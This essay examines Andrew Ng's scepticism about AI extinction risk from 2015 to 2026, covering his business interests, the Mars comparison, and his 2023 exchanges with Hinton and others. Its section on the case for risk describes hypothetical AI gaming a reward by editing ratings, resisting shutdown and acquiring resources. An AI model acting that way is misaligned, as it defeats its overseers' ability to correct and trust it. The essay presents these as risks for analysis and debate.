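# Andrew Ng on AI extinction risk, from "overpopulation on Mars" in 2015 to 2026

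## Who is Andrew Ng, and what would count as a change of mind?

Andrew Ng is a British-American computer scientist, teacher and investor, born in London in 1976. He made his name in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data rather than follow rules written by a programmer. He is also among the field's best-known sceptics of the idea that AI could kill everyone. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and he has returned to the subject many times since. Meanwhile, some of the most eminent AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies have signed a public warning about human extinction. Whether Ng has also changed his mind depends on what counts as a change.

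### Career and business interests

Ng wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect more. He began teaching at Stanford University in 2002 and later directed its AI laboratory. His early projects there included a helicopter that flew itself. His work with reinforcement learning since he was a student has some bearing on the dispute, because much of the worry about AI concerns machines that learn to collect a reward in ways their designers did not want.

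In 2011 Ng became the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's project on deep learning, which uses large networks of simple computing units loosely modelled on neurons. One of its networks learned to recognize cats from YouTube videos without being told what a cat was. That year, according to his website, he also taught an online machine-learning course that Stanford offered to more than 100,000 students. The course led to Coursera, the online course company he founded with his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller in 2012. In May 2014 he joined the Chinese search company Baidu as chief scientist, in charge of an AI group of about 1,300 people. He made the Mars comparison while in that job, which he left in April 2017.

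Since then he has mostly built companies. The table lists his main current positions. The dates come largely from Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), which has a biography of each director.

| Position | Since | What the business does |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman, Coursera | 2014 | Sells online courses |
| Founder, DeepLearning.AI | June 2017 | Teaches AI; publishes *The Batch*, a weekly newsletter that opens with a letter from Ng |
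| Executive chairman, LandingAI (chief executive until August 2024) | October 2017 | Sells software that interprets images |
| Managing general partner, AI Fund | January 2018 | Starts AI companies and invests in them |
| Director, Amazon | April 2024 | Retail, cloud computing and access to AI models |
| Managing partner, AI Aspire | July 2025 | Advises firms on AI strategy |
| Founder and chief executive, LearnVector | 2026 | Is building AI tutors for adults |

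Two of these involve large recent sums. In May 2025, AI Fund announced that it had raised about $190 million for a second fund, after $175 million for its first (AI Fund, 2025). Its backers include Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, and it has co-founded more than 40 companies, according to the *AI Fund* page of Andrew Ng's website. In July 2026, Coursera, which Ng chairs, agreed to invest $100 million in LearnVector, which he founded, for roughly a third of the company, as Axios reported in *Coursera investing $100 million in Andrew Ng's new startup* (2026). Coursera's chief executive, Greg Hart, told Axios that the company had followed the steps required for such a related-party deal, including review by a special board committee.

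Ng stands to gain when more people learn about AI and build products with it, and strict limits on AI development could cost his companies money. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. People who disagree with him have interests too, and some of them run the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. His current businesses don't explain where his scepticism came from, since most of them did not exist in 2015. But he was already a senior AI executive and Coursera's chairman by then, so he has had something at stake for as long as he has commented publicly on the subject. Comparing dates can help show whether any change in what he says followed a new job or investment.

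### The argument for extinction risk

Extinction risk here means the chance that every human dies, with AI as a decisive cause. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers outcomes in which people survive but civilisation collapses for good, or humanity permanently loses its say over the future.

People who fear extinction usually start from how capable AI could become. They see no reason why it should stop improving at the human level, and they expect that it may one day reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This could happen quickly if AI systems learn to do AI research, because each generation could help design a better one. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a 2026 post that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human ability, and that people might lose control of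 the result. Common Dreams covered the post in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The capability of such systems would not be dangerous if they reliably did what people wanted. On this view, they may not, because engineers train a modern system instead of writing its goals into it. During training, the system produces an output, a scoring process rates it, and the training software adjusts the system's internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more common. The finished system may then behave as intended in training and differently elsewhere. Suppose a company trains an assistant on customers' satisfaction ratings. The assistant may learn to solve customers' problems, to flatter them, or, if it has access to the ratings database, to edit the ratings. All three raise the score, and none requires malice or consciousness.

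An AI system might also resist correction. If a system built to cure a disease is switched off, it can't finish the task, so preventing the switch-off becomes a useful subgoal. So does acquiring money and computing power, which help with almost any task. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2026 that even with no bad actor involved, an AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). Researchers use the term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.

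Loss of control would not necessarily lead to human extinction. The system would also need the means to kill billions of people, and its plans would have to conflict with human survival, not just human authority. Those who worry most reply that the system would not have to be hostile, since humans have wiped out many species without disliking them, by taking the land they lived on. A sceptic can answer that it might be easier for a powerful system to work around people, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

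A person could also cause the disaster on purpose, for instance by directing a capable and obedient AI system to design a pathogen. This could happen even if AI systems had no unintended goals and never resisted correction, but it would require someone who wants everyone dead or is willing to risk it.

Leaving misuse aside, the argument is a chain, and its probability is a product:

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

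Here A means that AI systems surpass people within some period, B that they pursue goals nobody intended, C that they successfully resist correction, and D that everyone then dies. Someone who puts A at 80 per cent and each of the others at 50 per cent gets a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who agrees about A but puts each of the others at 10 per cent gets 0.08 per cent, or about one in 1,250. These numbers are only illustrative, but two people can agree about how fast AI will advance and still differ more than a hundredfold on the chance of extinction.

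### The 2023 extinction statement

The best-known expression of this worry is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023, two months after Elon Musk and others had signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

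Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day it appeared. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta had signed, the organisers noted in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023). Some signatories had worked closely with Ng. Ian Goodfellow, co-author of a standard textbook on deep learning, had been his student at Stanford, and Peter Norvig had taught in the same 2011 round of Stanford online courses. Ng is not among the first fifty names on the Center's list.

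The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or policy, which presumably made it easier for so many people to sign. It also means that whether someone signed is a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is. A person who thinks the chance is one in a thousand could sign in good conscience, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million. Someone who thinks it is one in twenty could refuse, perhaps because she wants governments to deal with present harms first.

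### Estimate, reasons, tone and engagement

"He changed his mind" can refer to at least four different things, and each leaves its own traces in a public record.

An estimate is how likely a person thinks an outcome is, in numbers or words. A usable estimate specifies the event and the period. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, NDTV Profit reported. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned about AI, puts it above 50 per cent over the same period, according to International Business Times UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026). Common Dreams gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent without a period, which makes it harder to compare with the other two. The period matters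 because a steady 10 per cent chance per decade compounds to about 65 per cent over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Two dated statements giving clearly different numbers for the same event over the same period would be good evidence that Ng changed his estimate. So would a plain admission that he had revised his view. A shift in wording from "impossible" to "very unlikely" is weaker evidence, because it might reflect new thinking or just politeness, and one instance isn't enough to tell which. A figure that someone else passed on from a private meeting also deserves less weight than one Ng wrote down himself. Opposition to a particular law is weak evidence either way, because people who agree about a risk often disagree about what to do.

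Reasons are the premises behind the estimate, and they can change completely while the estimate stays the same. A researcher might think there is a 1 per cent chance of human-level AI this century, and a 10 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if it came. Her estimate is one in a thousand. Ten years later she thinks human-level AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, but she has become so confident in safety engineering that she puts the chance of disaster, given its arrival, at 0.2 per cent. Her estimate is still one in a thousand, but she now holds it for largely different reasons. In a public record, such a change appears when a premise central to the earlier argument is gone, or when the argument now depends on a new one. Essays and long interviews are the best places to look for this, because a speaker with ninety seconds on a stage may give one reason out of five without having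 given up the other four.

Tone is how a person talks about the claim and the people who make it. It is the easiest of the four to notice and probably the easiest to misread. A fair comparison uses similar settings, such as two newsletters or two stage remarks, because most people are blunter aloud than in print. Headlines should not count, since editors write them.

Someone's tone about extinction risk can change while their estimate stays the same, or the reverse, as two invented cases show. In 2016, a professor says that people who fear extinction have watched too many films, and puts the risk this century at one in a thousand. In 2024, after spending a week with some of them, she calls them careful and sincere but gives the same estimate. An engineer also puts the risk at one in a thousand in 2016, and calls the same people hysterics. In 2024 he still calls them hysterics, but when an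 interviewer presses him for a number, he says one in fifty. Only the engineer's estimate has changed, rising twentyfold, though most listeners would guess that the professor was the one who had changed her mind.

Engagement means seeking out the other side's arguments, restating them and answering them. Evidence of it includes conversations with named people and a summary that opponents would accept as their own position. Signs that it has lapsed include attacking a claim nobody makes and repeating an old reply after the other side has answered it. Engagement doesn't require courtesy or agreement, so the talks Ng sought in 2023 with researchers who feared extinction count as engagement whatever he concluded from them.

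## What did the comparison with Mars claim?

Ng used the comparison at least four times between February 2015 and March 2017, in different words each time. In the longer versions, he makes an argument and admits that the danger from AI might one day be real. People usually quote the comparison as a one-liner, which makes it sound like a denial that AI could ever endanger anyone.

### The versions, from 2015 to 2017

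Ng had made most of the argument before he made the comparison with Mars. *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), published on 2 February 2015, includes his emailed answer to the question of whether AI was a potential threat. Ng thought that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown. Software was becoming more intelligent, he wrote, but that did not mean it was about to become sentient (able to feel and experience things). He called the hype "an unnecessary distraction" from technology's effect on jobs.

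In an interview with Fusion, an American news site, at the end of February 2015, Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Hundreds of years from now, he said, people may have colonised Mars, and pollution there may be killing them. It would be a pressing issue then, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." Jezebel's website now hosts the text under the name of a successor site, as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. The interviewer had spoken to Ng the day before publication, and the robotics site Robohub linked to the interview on 27 February, in Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), so the remark dates from 26 February or earlier.

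Writers often trace the "killer robots" wording to a keynote that Ng gave in March 2015 at a conference held by the chip company Nvidia. The abstract, which JetsonHacks' *GTC 2015 Keynotes* (2015) reprinted, does not mention Mars. It describes deep learning as a technology that people had linked to "everything from world peace to evil killer robots". Ng's talk was meant to separate hype from reality. At the same conference, Elon Musk had told Nvidia's chief executive on stage that "strong" AI worried him more than specialised systems, according to Smith (2015), in *NVIDIA GTC 2015 Keynote Live Blog*.

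A firmly dated report of the killer-robots version comes from a year later. On 9 March 2016, Ng spoke at Structure Data, a technology conference in San Francisco. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted him comparing worry about killer robots "today" with worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng also wrote a version himself on the question-and-answer site Quora, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*. He left Baidu in April 2017, so the answer dates from no later than that. The last of the four comes from a talk at Stanford's business school, which Lynch (2017) reported on 11 March 2017.

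| Occasion | What he compared with overpopulation on Mars | What he said about the danger itself |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion interview, February 2015 | AI "turning evil" | Maybe hundreds or thousands of years off; "I don't know" |
| Quora answer, while at Baidu | "AI evil superintelligence" | No "realistic path to AI threatening humanity" |
| Structure Data, March 2016 | "Killer robots" | Possible some day; robots not even close now |
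| Stanford, reported March 2017 | "Evil AI killer robots" | No clear path to sentient AI; if it comes, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years |

Ng makes fun of different fears in different versions of the comparison, and they aren't equivalent. A killer robot could be a fairly stupid weapon, while a superintelligence might have no body. But every version includes the word "evil" or "killer", along with "today" or "right now". Each time, he also said that unemployment was the problem that deserved the attention.

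### A claim about priorities

The argument is fullest in the Fusion interview. Laid out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

- AI that turns on people is extremely far off, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years.
- No realistic path leads to it from the software that engineers write now. Ng connected turning evil with becoming sentient, and he thought the field was not on course for sentience.
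- Nobody can work productively on the problem yet.
- Therefore people should work on something else.

The comparison allows that the danger could be real. Ng told Fusion that "maybe there will be some AI that turn evil" in the distant future. Higginbotham reported that at Structure Data, Ng granted that robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about being killed by them. He did not object to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it", he said.

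A little notation makes the structure easier to see. The value of a year's work on a danger is roughly

V = p × L × r

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens, and r is the share of the risk that a year's work today would remove. The Mars comparison is mainly about r. If r is zero, the work is worthless even when p is 50 per cent, so nobody can read a value of p off the comparison alone. Ng clearly thought the danger was negligible for the coming decades. For the long run he gave no estimate, beyond "maybe".

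Ng sounds more dismissive in the Quora answer, where he wrote that fears of "evil killer AI" were leading policy makers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom". He was probably still talking about timing, since he had just listed the limits of AI "today" and his joke there was that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet". But a phantom is something that doesn't exist, so anyone who read only that answer could fairly conclude that he saw no danger at any date. In the Stanford report, Lynch states flatly that AI will not someday control the human race, but that sentence is hers, and the words she quotes from Ng are weaker.

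Readers disagreed about this at the time. On LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, someone posted the Fusion remarks under a headline saying that Ng "disses" concerns about unfriendly AI. Another member objected that Ng had said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which the commenter thought was true even of people who had looked into it. The poster changed the headline, which now reads *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. But a reply in the same thread, which also seems right, pointed out that Ng had chosen for his analogy a problem that it would be absurd to work on. Ng's reasons supported the view that it was too early to work on AI risk, but the analogy also implied that it was silly to raise the question.

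### Was dangerous AI centuries away?

Ng thought human-level AI was distant because, as he told Fusion, it would take "significantly different algorithms and ideas". As evidence, he cited English-to-Chinese translation systems. They had processed nearly all the parallel text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently. On Quora he added that almost all the economic value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. He said the supply of labelled data limited this approach.

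This shows that there was a gap, but not how long it would take to close. Ng more or less said so in the Quora answer, where he wrote that researchers in his group and elsewhere were hoping for a breakthrough in other kinds of learning, and that "none of us can predict when there will be one." If that's right, nobody could promise that the breakthrough was centuries away. The Fusion interviewer asked him directly about the next forty years, and noted that he didn't answer.

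When Ng said "hundreds of years", he seems to have meant "a very long time" rather than a calculated forecast. In the same interview, he used the phrase for both the colonisation of Mars and the day when computers might be creative.

Other experts expected a shorter wait. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey of the most-cited living AI researchers. They strongly expected that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person at some point this century, though they thought the timing was very hard to predict. This does not quite contradict Ng, since a machine that can do most jobs need not turn on people. But he would then have needed a reason to expect a gap of centuries between the two, and he did not give one.

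The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) objection was about uncertainty. Its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply to two other sceptics, listed as a misconception the idea that people who worry about human-level AI must be confident that it is near. People can worry because they don't know when it will arrive. The computer scientist David McAllester made the same point with an anecdote quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, used to say that human-level AI would arrive in five to five hundred years. Given that range, McAllester thought it prudent to consider the safety question.

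Suppose, for illustration, that making advanced AI safe takes forty years of research, and that advanced AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within forty years and a 35 per cent chance of arriving within sixty. Research that starts today then has a 20 per cent chance of finishing too late, which rises to 35 per cent if it starts in twenty years. This problem disappears if advanced AI is "hundreds of years" away, as Ng put it, which is why so much of the argument depended on a phrase he seems to have used loosely.

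The best support for Ng is the field's record of unmet promises. According to FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI, part II*, the *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. At that point it had learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts. A working engineer who had heard decades of such promises had good reason to discount the next one. That justifies predicting later dates than the enthusiasts did, but confidence in a timescale of centuries would need much more support.

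### Does a dangerous AI have to be evil?

When the Fusion interviewer asked about harm short of extinction, Ng answered that computers were becoming more intelligent, but that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". At Stanford two years later, he again said he was not concerned because he saw no path to sentience. On this view, a machine must be sentient before it can want to hurt anyone.

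People who feared AI had never relied on it being malevolent. Luke Muehlhauser, who was MIRI's director when Ng spoke to Fusion, wrote a reply to him and later filed it under "timelines" and "malevolence confusion" in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015). The second label refers to the belief that a machine must mean harm in order to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote that an AI "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you", in a list of statements that he challenged sceptics to deny. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could use the atoms people are made of, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. Caplan (2016), a sceptical economist, took up the challenge and readily agreed with part of it, that AIs are not "automatically nice".

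The evening before Ng's Structure Data talk, a Google program won at the board game Go. Such a program chooses moves that make a win more likely, and some of those moves wreck the opponent's plans. It can do this without hating him or being aware that he exists. A Go program can act only on a Go board, but it shows that a system can work effectively against what a person wants without having any feelings about it, so the absence of sentience is not much of a safeguard.

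In partial defence of Ng, he was answering the version of the worry that journalists brought to him, and public discussion in 2015 was full of talk about killer robots. Others heard the argument the same way. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that year that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The science writer Michael Shermer relied on that passage, and a reply to Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made the same correction that Muehlhauser had made to Ng. The misreading was common among clever people, but the people Ng disagreed with had published their actual argument.

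A better defence drops the word "evil". Ng also said that there was no realistic path from "the stuff we work on today", and one can accept that without taking a view on sentience. He told Garling that deep learning was very good at one thing, learning to map an input to an output. A program that maps a photograph to a caption doesn't plan ahead or have any use for money, so the usual argument about harmful subgoals doesn't apply to it. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, made a similar argument. In a post that he marked as not entirely serious, he wrote that a robot takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with a huge engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the post in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, which he gave the same two labels as his reply to Ng.

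Ng's claim holds up well as a description of the software of 2015. MIRI conceded this, saying that nobody was asking whether robot vacuum cleaners and chatbots could take over the world. The worry was about what researchers would build later, and some of them, including people in Ng's own group, were already looking for something beyond supervised learning. Several commenters on LessWrong made the simpler complaint that programs do what their code specifies, which may differ from what the programmer intended. One of them thought this danger was no further off than a self-driving car that swerves into a crowd to avoid a dog. Another replied that every technology brings safety problems, and that when fire burned people, nobody concluded that humanity should give it up until someone had proved it friendly. He added that a car crash is very different from AI taking over the world. Ng could have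 accepted both the concern about programming errors and this reply to it.

### Could anyone have worked on it in 2015?

Even if the danger was real and the date uncertain, Ng could still say there was nothing useful to do yet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has been the best-known critic of this idea. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which TIME's *Stuart Russell* summarises, he imagines that an alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity's automatic reply says it is out of the office. Nobody would think that reply sensible, even with the aliens decades away.

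Russell also answered the Mars comparison with what he thought was a closer parallel, a project to move the human race to Mars without any thought about what people would breathe when they got there. In his version, people are already paying for the journey, as companies were already paying for ever more capable AI. Overpopulation builds up slowly, so colonists would see it coming and could deal with it over generations, but a lack of air would kill them on the first day. Waiting is reasonable if AI danger resembles overpopulation, but if it resembles the lack of air, someone has to solve the problem before arrival, and when to start depends on how long that takes.

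In a passage that FastML quotes, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI wanted more safety work immediately, even though it did not think human-level AI was likely in the next decade or two. He expected the problem to be harder than managing climate change and to need "several decades of careful preparation". FastML's blogger sided with Ng and replied that climate change is science, while human-level AI was still science fiction. He grouped it with giant asteroids and hostile aliens. The asteroid is a poor example, since astronomers do search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and few people call that a waste of time.

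Ng's side had a good argument, though, that a problem's difficulty doesn't make early work on it useful. Commenters on the blog Slate Star Codex compared AI safety in 2015 with computer security in 1945. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking then, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, out of reach of German spies. Even someone as able as Turing couldn't have protected networks whose design nobody had thought of yet. McAllester took the risk seriously, but he also expected the early stages of human-level AI to be safe and to make "an excellent test bed" for safety methods. If he was right, some of the most useful work had to wait for those stages.

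Research results from those years are better evidence than any analogy. Ng had helped start one relevant line of work in 2000, when he and Russell published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, about programs that watch someone act and infer what reward that person is pursuing. They did not present it as protection against superintelligence, but Russell later built his approach to safe AI around the same idea, that a machine should learn what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal. In June 2017, three months after the report of Ng's Stanford talk, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People looked at pairs of short video clips and picked the better behaviour, and the program learned a reward from their choices. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, a task whose reward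 is hard to write by hand. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

Institutional steps were also possible. The Fusion interviewer pointed out that Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google.

The claim that nobody could work on the problem productively was too strong, because researchers could use existing systems to study how to give a learning system the right goal. A sceptic can fairly reply that this was ordinary engineering that would have happened anyway, and that a method for teaching backflips may fail on a machine smarter than the people training it. In 2015, nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe or could test a proposal on one. If that is all Ng meant when he said "I don't know how to productively work on that", he was right, and most people at MIRI would have agreed.

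### The nearer problem: jobs

Ng consistently pointed to job losses as the problem to worry about instead. In the February 2015 email he called the challenge to labour the biggest problem technology had posed for centuries, and gave the example of 3.5 million American truck drivers whose work self-driving vehicles might affect. He told Fusion that smart machines might displace workers across many fields at once, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. In The Ringer's *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's Brain* (January 2017), Ng said he was "so glad" that the interviewer had asked about jobs and not killer robots.

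At Structure Data he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income, a regular payment from the government that people could live on. He doubted the United States was ready for it and thought paying people to study might work better. By the time of the Stanford talk he was recommending a safety net that pays the unemployed to learn new skills. In his Quora answer he named his own company, Coursera, as part of the solution, but added that education alone would not be enough.

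At Stanford he went further and said that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" job displacement, a problem he wanted Silicon Valley to own up to. This charge is about motives, or at least effects, so it can't show that the feared disaster is impossible. Truck drivers could lose their jobs in one decade and everyone could face a dangerous AI in a later one. The two worries compete only if one takes money or attention from the other. Ng's complaint about misallocated resources looks weak when applied to money, since by Muehlhauser's count only a handful of people were working on the safety of advanced AI. He had a stronger case about the attention of politicians and journalists, since his own interviewers kept asking about the robots.

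## Whom did he talk to in 2023, and what did he conclude?

From 2015 to 2017, Ng mostly discussed dangerous AI when journalists asked him about killer robots. In June 2023 he raised the subject himself, publicly asking to hear from people who could explain how AI might wipe out humanity. He talked to some of them over the next few months, and by the end of October he had concluded that their arguments were vague and their fears overblown.

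### Against the six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Bengio and Russell signed it. Bengio told WNYC Studios, a New York radio and podcast producer, that the signatories were asking companies to stop only their work on very powerful systems, not all AI research. He saw "a non-negligible risk" that such systems could soon disrupt democracies, and thought further advances could lead to a loss of control.

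Ng opposed the letter that spring in a video conversation with LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he objected that models better than GPT-4 would help people in education and healthcare, so a pause would do harm too. He didn't expect competing companies and countries to keep to a pause, and he thought a law forcing them to would be even worse. He preferred more safety research, along with auditing, transparency and public funding for basic research.

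He also doubted that a six-month pause would matter. He thought that another thirty or fifty years of progress would "maybe" produce some sort of AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which Ng means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). Six months is 1 per cent of fifty years but 10 per cent of five, so his objection is weaker if AGI could arrive sooner.

On extinction itself, Ng sounded much as he had in 2015. He listed bias and job losses among the real worries and "evil sentient killer robots" among the speculative ones. He called talk of AI doom another type of hype, like the excitement about self-driving cars, which he admitted he had shared. He argued that an AI could escape only by outsmarting billions of people who didn't want it to harm them, which he called "an implausible scenario for decades or maybe centuries or maybe even longer".

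### "I don't get it"

On 5 June, six days after the extinction statement came out, Ng posted a video about it on Twitter. "I have to admit, I don't get it," he said, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*. He asked viewers what they thought and who could explain the risk to him. Lang (2023) passed the request on to LessWrong members the same day in *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*.

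Ng set out his position more fully that week in his newsletter, in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (Ng, 2023). He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". He accepted that AI had other risks, among them inaccurate outputs and concentration of power, but he thought that better healthcare, safer cars and cheaper goods would far outweigh them. Then he listed four commentators who had pushed back on the idea of extinction:

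- Chris Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, pointed to a large, quiet majority of AI researchers who build useful software and think the risks can be mitigated.
- Emily Bender, a linguist, said that talk of doom distracts people from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and data theft.
- Matteo Wong, a journalist at The Atlantic, called the doom talk "a decoy". Ng added that time regulators spend on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has publicly considered letting it do, is time they don't spend on privacy or competition law.
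- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic. Ng thought the argument sound, though he was more worried than Andreessen about job losses.

Only Manning and Andreessen address how likely extinction is, and only indirectly. Bender and Wong could be right about the distraction even if the danger were real. Manning's point is about how many researchers share the worry, but most researchers may be quiet because they haven't studied the question. Andreessen argues from past scares that came to nothing. Ng recommended Pessimists Archive, a website that collects such scares, like the fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. The collection is a useful warning, but a list of foolish panics leaves out warnings that proved right, such as the early ones about asbestos. Ng partly acknowledged this problem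 when he wrote that the current wave felt similar to earlier ones but had "buy-in from prominent scientists".

That apparently made him look further. He named Bengio and Hinton as signatories he really respected, and he wrote that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind" because of his regard for some of the people who disagreed with him. He said he was already speaking with a few people and would report back, and he asked readers to suggest others. Asking for suggestions was a good idea, because a sceptic who picks his own opponents can easily pick weak ones. He made no similar offer when he discussed the subject between 2015 and 2017.

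### The conversation with Hinton

By 11 June, Ng had spoken to Hinton, who had recently left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI. Ng posted on Twitter about the discussion, and Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* described what the two men said.

Ng and Hinton wanted AI researchers to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists have on global warming. Policymakers will ask researchers for technical advice, and Hinton warned that if the researchers disagree, "it becomes easier for others to cherry-pick opinions that suit their agendas". He hoped researchers could at least agree on some of the main threats and how urgent they were.

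That would be harder for AI researchers than for climate scientists, who have temperature records going back to the nineteenth century and know how greenhouse gases trap heat. AI researchers have no measurements of extinction risk and don't agree on how AI could cause extinction. Hinton and Ng proposed to start with technical questions that bear on the risk and see whether agreement on those would lead to agreement on the risk itself.

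One such question was whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, understand what they are saying. To predict the next word, a model turns each word into a set of numerical features and computes how all these features interact. Hinton thought that this process amounts to understanding and resembles what brains do, whereas some researchers see the models as little more than counts of which words tend to occur together. Ng and Hinton both thought that the models understand the world in some sense. LeCun, Ng's ally in the dispute over the pause, had told him only weeks earlier that the same systems had a "very superficial understanding of reality", so on this point Ng was closer to Hinton, who was warning about AI, than to LeCun.

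This is real common ground, but we can't infer much about extinction risk from it. A system that understands people may be better at deceiving them, but it may also be better at grasping what they want and what would horrify them. Ng could therefore accept Hinton's premise and still see no danger. The two also didn't reach the agreement they had hoped for. Buntz (2026) reported in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that they still differed when they shared a stage in Las Vegas three years later.

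### The Halloween letter

Ng described his conversations in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), in the Halloween issue of his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that he had sought out people who were worried about extinction to find out how they thought it could happen. He described two answers. A bad actor might use AI to create a bioweapon, or an AI system might inadvertently drive humans to extinction, much as humans have unknowingly done to other species.

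He did not name anyone he had spoken to, so readers can't tell who made which argument, or whether Hinton made either. Later that year, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said he had spoken with "many of the leading voices" who worry about catastrophe, and with biologists about bioweapons, and still saw no plausible path to extinction.

He found the arguments he had heard "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". They came down to "it could happen", he wrote, and trying to show that it couldn't was "akin to proving a negative". He added that he couldn't prove AI won't drive humans to extinction, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead space aliens to find us and wipe us out.

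The rest of the letter is about the harm Ng thought the fear was doing. High-school students taking courses from Kira Learning, an AI Fund portfolio company, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause human extinction, and they didn't want to be part of that. Ng asked whether such talk was scaring students away from careers that would be good for them and for society. He also said many worried people were sincere, but listed incentives that others had to spread fear. In an interview the same week, he again called the threat vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

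The students' worry does real harm if the danger is imaginary, but if the danger is real, some of them may be making a reasonable choice and others might be the people safety research needs. Their reaction isn't evidence of how likely extinction is. Ng did not say how many students had spoken up, and he has a financial interest in the company that teaches them.

Ng's conclusion was nearly the same in October as in June, but he explained the disagreement differently. In June he said he didn't understand how AI could lead to extinction, and allowed that he might be missing something. In October he blamed the other side for offering nothing definite to understand. The fears he described had also changed. In spring he was still talking about evil, sentient robots, but neither scenario in the Halloween letter requires a machine with feelings or bad intentions. The conversations seem to have taught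 him something about what his opponents believed, though they had no visible effect on how likely he thought extinction was.

### Who has to prove what?

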